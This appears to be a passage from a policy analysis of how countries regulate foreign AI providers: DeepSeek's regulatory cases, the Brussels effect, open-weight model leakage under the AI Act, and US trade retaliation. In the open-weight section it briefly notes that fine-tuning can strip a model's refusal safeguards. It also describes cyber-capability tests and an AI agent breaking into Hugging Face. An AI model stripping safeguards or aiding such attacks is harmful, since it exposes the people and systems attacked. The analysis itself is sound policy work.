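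DeepSeek's app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, 72 days after it left. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance partial. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

### Why South Korea got more than Italy

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference: the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, stricter Korean rules on local representatives, and the possibility that South Korea mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country.

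The Korean regulator had a reputation for tough enforcement. In 2024 it fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won (about $1.4 million), and in a case about the payment company Kakao Pay it ordered the deletion of a model, according to IAPP. But both companies had large businesses in South Korea, while DeepSeek had a free app. The Italian regulator also had a reputation for toughness, having kept ChatGPT out of Italy for four weeks. DeepSeek may have feared the Korean regulator more than the Italian one, but it isn't obvious from their records why.

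South Korea's rules on representatives explain less of DeepSeek's response. DeepSeek had appointed a representative by late February 2025, before South Korea tightened the rules in April. The rules require a foreign company that already has a Korean office to name that office as its representative, but DeepSeek had no such office.

DeepSeek had about 50,000 daily users in South Korea, roughly one person in a thousand. The country's AI law now requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative at 20 times that number. Complying with the GDPR would have helped DeepSeek in the European Union, which has about 450 million people. The market explanation therefore works only if the company expected to earn much more in South Korea later, or had already given up on Europe.

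Christakis and Raj also mention that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees at the time. With a dozen regulators writing at once, a small company might answer the most helpful one and neglect the rest. That is a good explanation for a poor reply in January 2025, but it becomes a bad one as the months pass, because drafting a serious answer to the Garante would not take a year.

A better explanation is that South Korea and Italy asked for different things. South Korea wanted a lawful basis for sending data abroad, deletion of the data DeepSeek had wrongly passed on, and clearer information for users. DeepSeek could do all this and still run the service from China. The Italian order treated storage in China as a breach in itself, so complying fully might have required new data centres, as with the Berlin request that DeepSeek ignored.

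Admitting that the law applied was also riskier for DeepSeek in Europe than in South Korea. ADVANT Nctm points out that any national privacy regulator in the EU can pursue a foreign company until it has a recognised base there. If DeepSeek had conceded to Italy that the law applied, it would have weakened its position against every other EU regulator. In South Korea it faced one regulator and could settle with it.

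DeepSeek's dealings with Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, support this view. The AGCM opened an investigation in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not properly warn Italians that its chatbot makes things up. It closed the case that December after DeepSeek offered commitments. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, further warnings on legal, medical and financial questions, and an Italian translation of its terms, all within 90 days. It also promised to work on reducing the errors, which any AI company would want to do anyway. If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, the AGCM can reopen the case and fine it up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

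This case and the privacy case both involved DeepSeek and Italy, so neither the size of the Italian market nor a general contempt for Italian law can explain why the AGCM got an agreement and the privacy regulator did not. The AGCM's request was easy to meet, and it could accept promises without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The company may also have found better lawyers by then.

All of this evidence comes from one company over about a year, and the cases affected one another. When the South Korean regulator emailed DeepSeek, the company had just seen what happened when it told the Italian regulator that the law did not apply. It might have responded the same way to the South Korean regulator if that email had come first. The evidence is enough to suggest that a regulator should start with a written list of things the provider can do quickly. It cannot show how much of DeepSeek's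 cooperation in South Korea came from the list and how much from fear of the regulator.

### The Brussels effect

Sometimes a provider obeys one country's rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 because it happens most often with EU rules. She calls the effect de facto when companies voluntarily change their products worldwide, and de jure when other governments then copy the rule.

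Bradford sets five conditions for companies to adopt one market's rules worldwide. The market must be large, and its government must be able to write and enforce detailed rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too. They must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. A company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow Europe's rules, whereas a bank can escape a financial rule by shifting its money to another country. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for the regulated market.

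The last condition decides most AI cases, and it depends on what the rule requires. Suppose the EU tells Larch, the invented Canadian company, to check its users' ages. Larch will check only European users, because limiting the check to Europe costs an extra €1 million in engineering, while checking everyone would drive away customers worth €30 million. Suppose the EU then requires Larch to train a dangerous chemical ability out of its model. Larch will sell the safer model everywhere, because that would lose €5 million in sales, while maintaining a second model for the rest of the world would cost €80 million.

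Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the AI Act was still a draft. They expected parts of the Act to change products abroad, most probably those of large American technology companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk. They also pointed out that a separate version costs more the earlier in development it has to diverge. Using different training data therefore costs more than changing a warning label, which can be done just before release.

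The evidence since then fits that distinction fairly well. When ChatGPT returned to Italy in 2023, OpenAI offered its new privacy information across Europe and, in some cases, outside it, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). A notice and a form are easy to extend to other countries. In March 2025, DeepSeek let Koreans keep their prompts out of training, but Christakis and Raj found no equivalent for Europeans in January 2026. DeepSeek had already built the feature but did not want to lose more training data than it had to.

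Companies have also changed their training practices only for data from one region. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish regulator, Meta paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed in May 2025 with better notices and an easier way to object. X agreed in 2024 to permanently stop using Europeans' posts to train Grok, after the Irish regulator took it to court. These agreements changed the models that everyone uses, because the models weren't trained on the European posts concerned, but the agreements didn't protect Americans' posts.

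After the scandal over sexual images in January 2026, X stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. This restriction applied to all users worldwide, but X blocked the generation of such pictures only in countries where they were illegal. The worldwide restriction was probably due more to public outrage than to any one country's law.

Christakis and Raj conclude that the Brussels effect fell short in DeepSeek's first year, because the company grew fast elsewhere while claiming that European law did not apply to it. Their conclusion is a fair warning to regulators who take the effect for granted, but a weaker objection to Bradford's theory, which predicts compliance only from companies that badly want the European market. DeepSeek's chatbot was free and earned little revenue in Europe, so the company was always unlikely to be one of them.

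A country with 400,000 users cannot make a provider retrain a model, but if the EU does, the country's residents will get the retrained model too. This Brussels effect helps much less with service duties, so a small country that wants suicide helplines or age checks will have to require them itself.

### Taking out one feature

A provider can stay in a country by removing only the part of its product that the law covers. Meta did this in Canada after parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023. The Act requires the largest platforms that make news available to pay news publishers. From 1 August, Meta avoided these payments by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada.

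The government had estimated that the Act would cost Meta about C$62 million a year. Meta said that news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and early figures from analytics firms showed no fall in Canadians' use of Facebook after Meta blocked news. Meta therefore lost very little by giving up news and had no good reason to leave Canada altogether.

Google also threatened to remove news links, then settled in November 2023 for C$100 million a year, well below the C$172 million the government had expected from it. Google had more to lose than Meta from removing news, because a search engine is much worse without it. The same law, applied to the same population, led Google to comply and Meta to withdraw partially.

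Meta's decision to block news harmed Canadian users and news outlets. During the wildfires of August 2023, people fleeing Yellowknife could not share news reports about the fires on Facebook. A year after the block began, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that the country's news outlets had lost about 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram.

Similarly, if a country required strict safeguards for companion chatbots, a large AI provider might switch off the companion feature there and keep selling its coding assistant. If the feature harms teenagers, removing it protects them as well as a safeguard would. But if the law aims to improve something people need, such as medical advice in their own language, they may lose it altogether. Before passing such a law, a government should estimate V for the feature it regulates as well as for the whole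 company.

### Late releases in Europe

A provider can also avoid the choice for a while by launching late. Several AI products reached the EU months after they appeared elsewhere.

| Product | First release elsewhere | First release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
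| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months |

Some providers have withheld new products from particular markets. In September 2024, for example, Meta released versions of its Llama models that can interpret images, but the licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

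Companies often blame European law for these delays, and they have an interest in doing so. Language and computing capacity can also hold up a launch. Britain had kept the GDPR almost word for word and still received Bard and Claude in the first wave, so the text of that law cannot be the whole reason. British regulators may have seemed easier to deal with, or the companies may have wanted to start in English-speaking countries.

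Apple's delay in releasing Apple Intelligence in the EU is the clearest case of a legal cause. In June 2024 the company said it would hold the features back because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires Apple to open parts of the iPhone's software to rivals. The law did not cover Macs in the same way, and Europeans with a recent Mac could use the features in American English from October 2024, while iPhone owners had to wait until spring 2025. Since the features and customers were the same, the most likely reason for the difference is the law, or Apple's dispute with the European Commission about it.

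The law had not changed when Apple released the features, so the delay was not a refusal to comply. A company may use a delay to adapt its product, and may also hope that impatient customers will complain to their government. In June 2023 the Irish privacy regulator said Google had not given it enough information about Bard, and Google added privacy controls before the launch in July.

A delay costs the provider a share of V. If a product would earn €120 million a year in Europe, a five-month delay costs €50 million, which may be worth paying to avoid a larger fine or a hurried redesign. Residents go without the product in the meantime, but they also avoid its earliest faults. For instance, OpenAI's March 2023 bug could not have exposed the card details of anyone in a country where ChatGPT was not yet available.

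## Open-weight models and the limits of a user threshold

Once a company has published a model's weights, residents can keep using the model even if their government blocks the company or drives it out. This continued use, called leakage, can happen even when the provider wants to withdraw the model. In August 2024 Runway, an American company, deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Other people uploaded copies, one of which became the second most downloaded model added to the site over the next year, behind DeepSeek's R1, according to figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

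### After the provider has gone

Suppose Larch, the invented Canadian company, runs a chatbot and also publishes the weights of Larch Open, the model behind it. In a country of one million people, 400,000 use the chatbot. The government orders better safeguards for teenagers, Larch refuses, and the government blocks the chatbot.

The chatbot's users lose access, but the local hospital is unaffected. It downloaded Larch Open last year to summarise patients' notes, and its copy runs without connecting to Larch. Within a few months, eight local firms are running chatbots on Larch Open, with 50,000 users each. One of them, Oak, has fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further on its own data) and sells it under the name Oak. A few hundred residents run the model at home.

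If the country's strictest duties start at 100,000 users, they covered Larch. They don't cover any of the eight firms, which have 50,000 users each, even though as many people use the model as before.

| Use after the block | Who is left to regulate | Duties that still work | What nobody can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local firms' chatbots | The firms | Age checks, filters, user counts | Change how Larch trained the model |
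| The hospital's copy | The hospital | Staff supervision, incident reports | Monitor or recall it from outside |
| Oak's renamed version | Oak | The same as for other chatbots, plus tests of Oak's changes | Trace copies if Oak publishes its weights |
| A copy on a home computer | The resident | Ordinary criminal law | Enforce any safety duty on a provider |

The government could close the gap in its threshold by adding up users for each model instead of each company. Every host would report how many users it has and which model it runs. The government would then have to decide whether Oak still counts as Larch Open, and answer the same question for many other modified models. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day.

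Leakage sometimes removes the harm that led to the block. Italy banned DeepSeek's service partly because it stored Italians' data in China. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity began running DeepSeek's R1 model on its own Western servers, so Italians who used R1 through Perplexity sent no data to DeepSeek.

### What the AI Act asks of open models

The European Commission counts offering weights for download as placing a model on the EU market, so a developer can be a provider there without running any service. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share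 the model without payment. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

A provider loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk. It must then meet every duty, including safety testing and having a representative, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass 10^25 training operations. Outsiders may struggle to check whether a model has passed this threshold. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot gave no figure for training computation when it announced that model in October 2026. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its abilities. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes a Commission spokesman saying in 2025 that DeepSeek had reached "frontier capabilities" with less computation.

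The Commission's guidelines also provide that a firm like Oak, which modifies a model, becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If training Larch Open took 3 × 10^25 operations, Oak would have to use more than 10^25. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), if Larch has not published its figure, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. Even above the limit, Oak would have to document only its own changes. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

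The amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Someone might use 3 × 10^21 operations to train Larch Open to stop refusing requests for attack software. That is a ten-thousandth of the original computation, far too little to make them a provider, but it could undo the safeguards on which Larch based its risk assessment. A better rule would also depend on whether a modification removes such a safeguard. The Commission's approach has a practical defence, because most modifications are harmless and the AI Office could not examine 200 new versions of Qwen a day. A rule about safeguards would also be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader.

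### What download figures show

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after the company released R1 in January 2025. During those months, Italy banned its chatbot and a dozen other European countries looked into the company. Christakis and Raj take the download figure from a US government evaluation and conclude that regulation had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's growth worldwide.

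The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. European privacy regulators were concerned with how the chatbot handled personal data and did not try to stop anyone from downloading the weights. DeepSeek was also little known before R1, and downloads of open models were rising generally. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of the main open language models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026.

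Use of DeepSeek stayed low in Europe and North America. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft researchers who put its market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 43 per cent in Russia and 11 to 18 per cent in parts of Africa. OpenAI does not serve China or Russia, which probably explains part of the difference.

Chinese developers now lead in open models, but by how much depends on the method of counting.

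| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, at most one per user per day | 17.1% Chinese, 15.8% American |
| Hugging Face (2026) | Downloads in the year before March 2026 | 41% Chinese |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 main language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion Chinese out of 2.04 billion, or 56% |
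| Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* | Alibaba's open-weight models, six months to August 2026 | More than 3 billion |

The methods behind these figures differ too much to show a trend. The 17.1 per cent is probably an undercount of Chinese models. The largest developer of the year in Longpre and colleagues' list, with 16.4 per cent of downloads, is an account that repackages other developers' models for ordinary computers. They therefore seem to have counted a repackaged Qwen model under that account and not under China. Alibaba's total works out at 500 million downloads a month, but Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February 2026, so Alibaba may be counting more broadly.

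Downloads are also a poor measure of use. One copy can serve a whole ministry, and a test program that fetches a model every night adds thirty downloads a month without anyone using the model. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion, so a government worried about the most capable models learns little from the totals.

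Other evidence does support the Chinese lead. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in research papers that relied on a single family of models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months, according to Lambert and Brand. Longpre and colleagues caution that OpenRouter has a limited user base.

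A government cannot use any of these measures to determine how many of its residents use a model. Hugging Face evidently has some information about where downloads come from, since it reports that a model typically gets most of its use in its developer's own region. It could give a government a national download figure, but that would count only the first person to receive each downloaded copy.

### How far open models trail closed ones

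Leakage would matter less if downloadable models were much weaker than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the gap was 93 days on 3 December 2026. This is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index of general ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because laboratories can reach a score privately before they release a model.

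The gap is wider in cyberattack capability, where it matters more for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had estimated four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten for earlier models. Both organisations tested models from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, judged that one of these, GLM-5.2, was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

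The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model handles an unfamiliar task. Overall, a dangerous ability that appears first in a closed model is likely to appear in a downloadable one within a year.

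Running the best open models at home is still hard. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly fifty times what a good gaming graphics card has. Most people who want to use the model will need a company to run it in a data centre, and a government can regulate that company. But the government's advantage is temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models from a year or less earlier.

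### Licences that exclude a region

Some developers publish weights worldwide but do not permit their use in certain places. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024, states that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". It also calls any use of the model or its output there unauthorised.

Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its image-reading Llama models is narrower, because Europeans may still use products that others build on them. For example, a company in Ohio can build an assistant on the models and sell it to people in Munich, even though a Munich company cannot legally build one itself.

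These licences can shift legal duties to another firm. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a firm that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. Suppose a Polish company ignores Tencent's licence and sells a video tool built on HunyuanVideo. It could take on Tencent's duties under the AI Act, but it would have trouble performing them. It could test the model, but not summarise training data it has never seen or correct a fault in copies that other people hold. Tencent could sue the company for breaking the licence, but has little reason to.

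If someone in Poland downloads the model and runs it at home, no firm takes over Tencent's duties. The licence only shifts blame from the developer to the user. A regulator should give little weight to a clause excluding its country's residents unless the developer also tries to keep them out, for example by asking the download site to refuse requests from excluded countries. The clause also disadvantages the developer. A model that Europeans may not use is hardly free and open-source in Europe, so Tencent would have difficulty claiming the Act's open-source exemption there.

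### Whether leakage matters

For most service duties, leakage is tolerable. Longpre and colleagues cite research that attributes 80 per cent of model use, and 95 per cent of revenue, to closed models. Teenagers who lose access to a chatbot will probably install another from the app store, and very few will rent a server and set up their own model. If the country makes every hosted chatbot check ages and respond properly to talk of suicide, it will protect most of the people it is worried about, including those who use Larch Open through a local firm.

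This argument fails for severe misuse, where a few people can do most of the harm. Suppose 20 of the country's 400,000 users want to attack hospitals. A rule that covered everyone else would reach 99.995 per cent of users and prevent none of the attacks. Those 20 also have the best reason to choose a model that nobody monitors. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these models are also much cheaper to run.

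Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. An attacker could do this from any country.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an agent running on OpenAI models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can.

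Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models. A software company that searches its code with the best closed model has perhaps six months to fix the flaws it finds before an open model can find them too. But a hospital that runs the software still has to install the fixes, and there is no comparable fix for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

### Who could take over the duties

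The best substitute for an absent provider is usually the firm that hosts the model for residents. It can filter answers, check ages and count its users, and if it is local, a court can seize its money. If it is foreign, the government faces the same enforcement problem it had with the provider. Regulating hosts also puts the cost of compliance on firms much smaller than Larch. If a proper risk assessment costs €500,000, the eight firms would pay a total of €4 million to assess the same model. They could instead share one assessment of the model and each write a short one about its own service.

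A business that uses a model in its own product is also easy to find. The AI Act requires a chatbot's provider to tell people that they are talking to a machine, whoever trained the model. A bank that builds a system to decide who gets a loan will have heavier duties, which the European Commission says include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Commission has proposed delaying these duties by up to 16 months from August 2026. Such rules protect the bank's customers from bad decisions but do not restrict an attacker who has the same model.

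Websites that distribute weights can remove a file, but they have to do it early. Hugging Face says that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A six-month investigation would end long after most people who wanted the model had it. Other users may also put the file back, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Controlling the largest models through cloud companies is more promising, because few people have 1.5 terabytes of suitable memory. A government could require these companies to check the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to run such a model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for foreign customers who train large models on American clouds. Cloud companies generally do not look at what their customers run, and making them look would expose any confidential data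 that businesses keep there. An identity check is less intrusive and gives investigators a name after an attack, but it would not help with models that fit on a home computer.

Only duties that apply before release can affect every copy of an open-weight model. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before it published the weights. Maier reports that, on the company's own test of writing working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. The removal therefore made little difference on this test, but Moonshot could not have made even that change to copies already on other people's machines.

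A regulator could test a model after its hosted service launches, while the developer can still withhold the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the hosted model in late October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left about eleven days, the same interval as for Kimi K3. That is too short for a serious evaluation of a model this capable. A rule requiring two months would be more useful, but it would also leave defenders who depend on open models two months further behind.

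The EU might get Moonshot to accept such a delay by threatening its paid service in Europe. A country with 400,000 users probably could not. A developer that publishes weights without selling anything has no local revenue for any country to threaten, but its home government could still impose the duty. The United States has such authority over Amazon, but the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models has reportedly not covered open models so far.

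## Retaliation by the provider's home government

A country that fines a foreign provider or blocks its service may face retaliation from the provider's home government. The United States, where most of the largest providers are based, can respond to a fine on Google with tariffs on unrelated goods such as wine or shoes. Since 2019 it has threatened tariffs over digital taxes, competition rules and orders to remove posts, and in July 2026 it imposed a tariff on most goods from Brazil.

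### How a Section 301 case runs

The usual legal basis for US retaliation is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows tariffs and other penalties against foreign practices that are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burden American commerce, including services. Section 301 became more important after the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's largest tariffs, which had relied on a different law. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that the administration used it in July 2026 for tariffs on more than 60 countries over forced labour.

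The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) investigates the practice, decides whether it is unfair and chooses the penalty. The dates below come from USTR announcements (2026) and a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

| Date | Step in the case against Brazil |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | USTR opens the investigation on Trump's instructions and asks Brazil for talks |
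| 3 September 2025 | First public hearing |
| 15–16 April 2026 | Formal talks with Brazil |
| 1 June 2026 | USTR finds Brazil's practices unreasonable and proposes a 25% tariff |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Second hearing, with 77 witnesses |
| 15 July 2026 | USTR confirms the tariff, on the last day the law allows |
| 22 July 2026 | The tariff takes effect |

Public comments had some influence on the details. After the second round, USTR exempted plain instant coffee and organic honey, among other things. But Brazil's shoemakers, clothing firms and machinery makers, none of which had done anything to an American technology company, asked for exemptions and did not get them.

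Section 301 lets USTR penalise any goods, even those unconnected with the dispute. USTR cannot put a tariff on a court order, and few Brazilian technology companies sell enough in America for a tariff on them to matter. A shoe factory that loses its American customers also has a strong reason to lobby its own government. A trade consultant quoted by 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, describes penalising unrelated goods as opening a second battlefield and considers it the most damaging feature of Section 301.

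USTR can target the goods that Americans can most easily do without. In July it exempted Brazilian beef, orange juice, energy products and aircraft. But on 25 November it proposed a 10 per cent tariff on finished aircraft and higher duties on some sugar, to "help bring Brazil to the table" (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). Shares in the aircraft maker Embraer fell by about 6 per cent (Vargas, *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets*, 2026).

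Brazil said it would not give in. Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) reports that the government still wants to negotiate but may go to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or retaliate. USTR will hold a hearing on the new proposal on 14 January 2027.

### What Brazil had done

USTR made six complaints about Brazil, including ones about illegal deforestation and market access for American ethanol. Only one concerned digital trade, and it covered court orders to remove political posts and suspend accounts, fines for disobeying those orders, the freezing of companies' assets, and the block of X. USTR also objected that Brazil favours Pix, its public payment system, over American competitors. Since the tariff covers all six complaints, nobody can say how much of it Brazil would have avoided by not acting against X.

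Public Citizen, an American consumer group, criticised the US Trade Representative in its statement *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil’s Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media* for treating limits on political misinformation as a reason for tariffs. The American complaint is strongest where Brazilian judges ordered companies to suspend the accounts of US residents worldwide, because those orders restricted what Americans could read from other Americans. A country that limits its orders to what its own residents see gives the United States a much weaker grievance, though it probably isn't completely protected from retaliation.

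The United States also acted against individuals. In July 2025 it revoked the visa of Justice Alexandre de Moraes and imposed financial sanctions on him, which it lifted in December. That month it also barred five Europeans from entry over what it called censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and the other four worked for private groups that campaign against hate speech and disinformation. A visa ban has almost no downside for the United States, and it could make officials hesitate to sign a decision against an American company.

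### Seven years of threats over digital taxes

Digital services taxes provide the best evidence of whether governments yield, because the United States has made the same demand of many of them. It opened its first case, against France, in July 2019, and cases against Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and others in June 2020.

| Country and date | American pressure | What happened to the tax |
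|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–21 | Plans for tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of goods, later 25% on $1.3 billion | France delayed collection in 2020, then resumed it |
| Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey, 2020–21 | 25% tariffs on about $2.1 billion of goods, which USTR suspended at once | All six kept their taxes |
| India, 2025 | Threat of broad new tariffs | India ended its 6% levy on online advertising |
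| Canada, 2025 | Trump broke off trade talks | Canada dropped its tax two days later |
| Britain, 2025 | Talks on a trade deal | Britain kept its tax in the deal it made in May |
| France, 2026 | Threat of a 100% tariff on wine | France was still charging the tax in July |

In 2021, USTR chose enough goods that its tariffs would raise roughly what American companies would owe in digital taxes. It never collected the tariffs. That October, Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain agreed with the United States that they would keep their digital taxes until a global agreement replaced them, and Turkey and India soon accepted similar terms. The global agreement, Pillar One, would let countries tax part of the profits that the largest companies earn from local customers. Governments have still not put it into effect, according to Thomadakis (2026), *Could a digital services tax become an EU own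 resource?*

Canada was the easiest target. It sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and the first payments of its tax were not due until 30 June 2025, so dropping the tax would not take away money the government was already spending. Trump ended trade talks on 27 June, and Canada agreed to drop the tax on 29 June.

Threats influenced India's decision to end its advertising levy less than they seem to have. India had already ended a separate 2 per cent levy, the one USTR had investigated, in August 2024, before Trump returned to office. The advertising levy ended on 1 April 2025, a day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

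Britain and France had been collecting their taxes for years, and they sell a much smaller share of their exports to America than Canada does. France also negotiates on trade as part of the EU. These differences probably explain the outcomes better than any difference in courage, though seven or eight cases are too few to prove it.

Yielding did little to protect Canada and India from tariffs. On 1 August 2025, the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent, and by the end of that month most Indian goods faced a 50 per cent tariff, half of it over India's purchases of Russian oil. A government considering whether to drop a safety rule should therefore ask what written commitments it will get in return.

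### The threats of June 2026

On 15 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine unless France abolished its digital tax. Later that month he extended the threat. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* says it applied to EU countries planning new digital taxes, while Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026) says it covered any country with a digital tax. Stan adds that the extension came a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States.

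A 100 per cent tariff is out of proportion to a 3 per cent tax, and it would stop much of the trade instead of recovering the money. Aslak Berg wrote in the Centre for European Reform's *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (2026) that the United States was making access to its market depend on obedience to its preferences, which the EU "cannot accept".

The European Commission had earlier dropped a digital levy from its plans for the EU budget starting in 2028, probably to avoid a quarrel with Washington, according to ITdaily's *EU Drops Digital Tax to Avoid Confrontation with US*. But by November 2026, EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which cited Politico.

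### The Google fine

On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Brandsit's *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (2026) breaks the fine into €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for its app store rules. Google had 60 days to change both practices or face further fines.

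The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, objected the same day. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he complained that the EU's fines on Google totalled more than 2 per cent of its budget, and said that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

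An announcement on social media does not open a case, and Brandsit found no proceedings against the EU on the US Trade Representative's official list on 27 July. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* explained that a new investigation would take months, but that Trump could revive an unfinished investigation from his first term into European digital taxes. By early December, no tariff over the fine had been reported.

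The United States has instead used existing tariffs. It charges 50 per cent on European steel and aluminium, and since November 2025 it has offered to reduce this if the EU softens its digital rules (Corlin, 2025, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees to soften digital*). European steelworkers are therefore affected by a dispute over the regulation of technology companies such as Google. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, 2025, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*). In October 2026 the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted a Politico report that Washington had renewed the warning.

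On 25 November 2026, USTR also proposed tariffs on goods from 14 economies, including the EU (Euronews, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included*, 2026). That case concerns excess factory capacity and would exist even if Europe had no digital rules.

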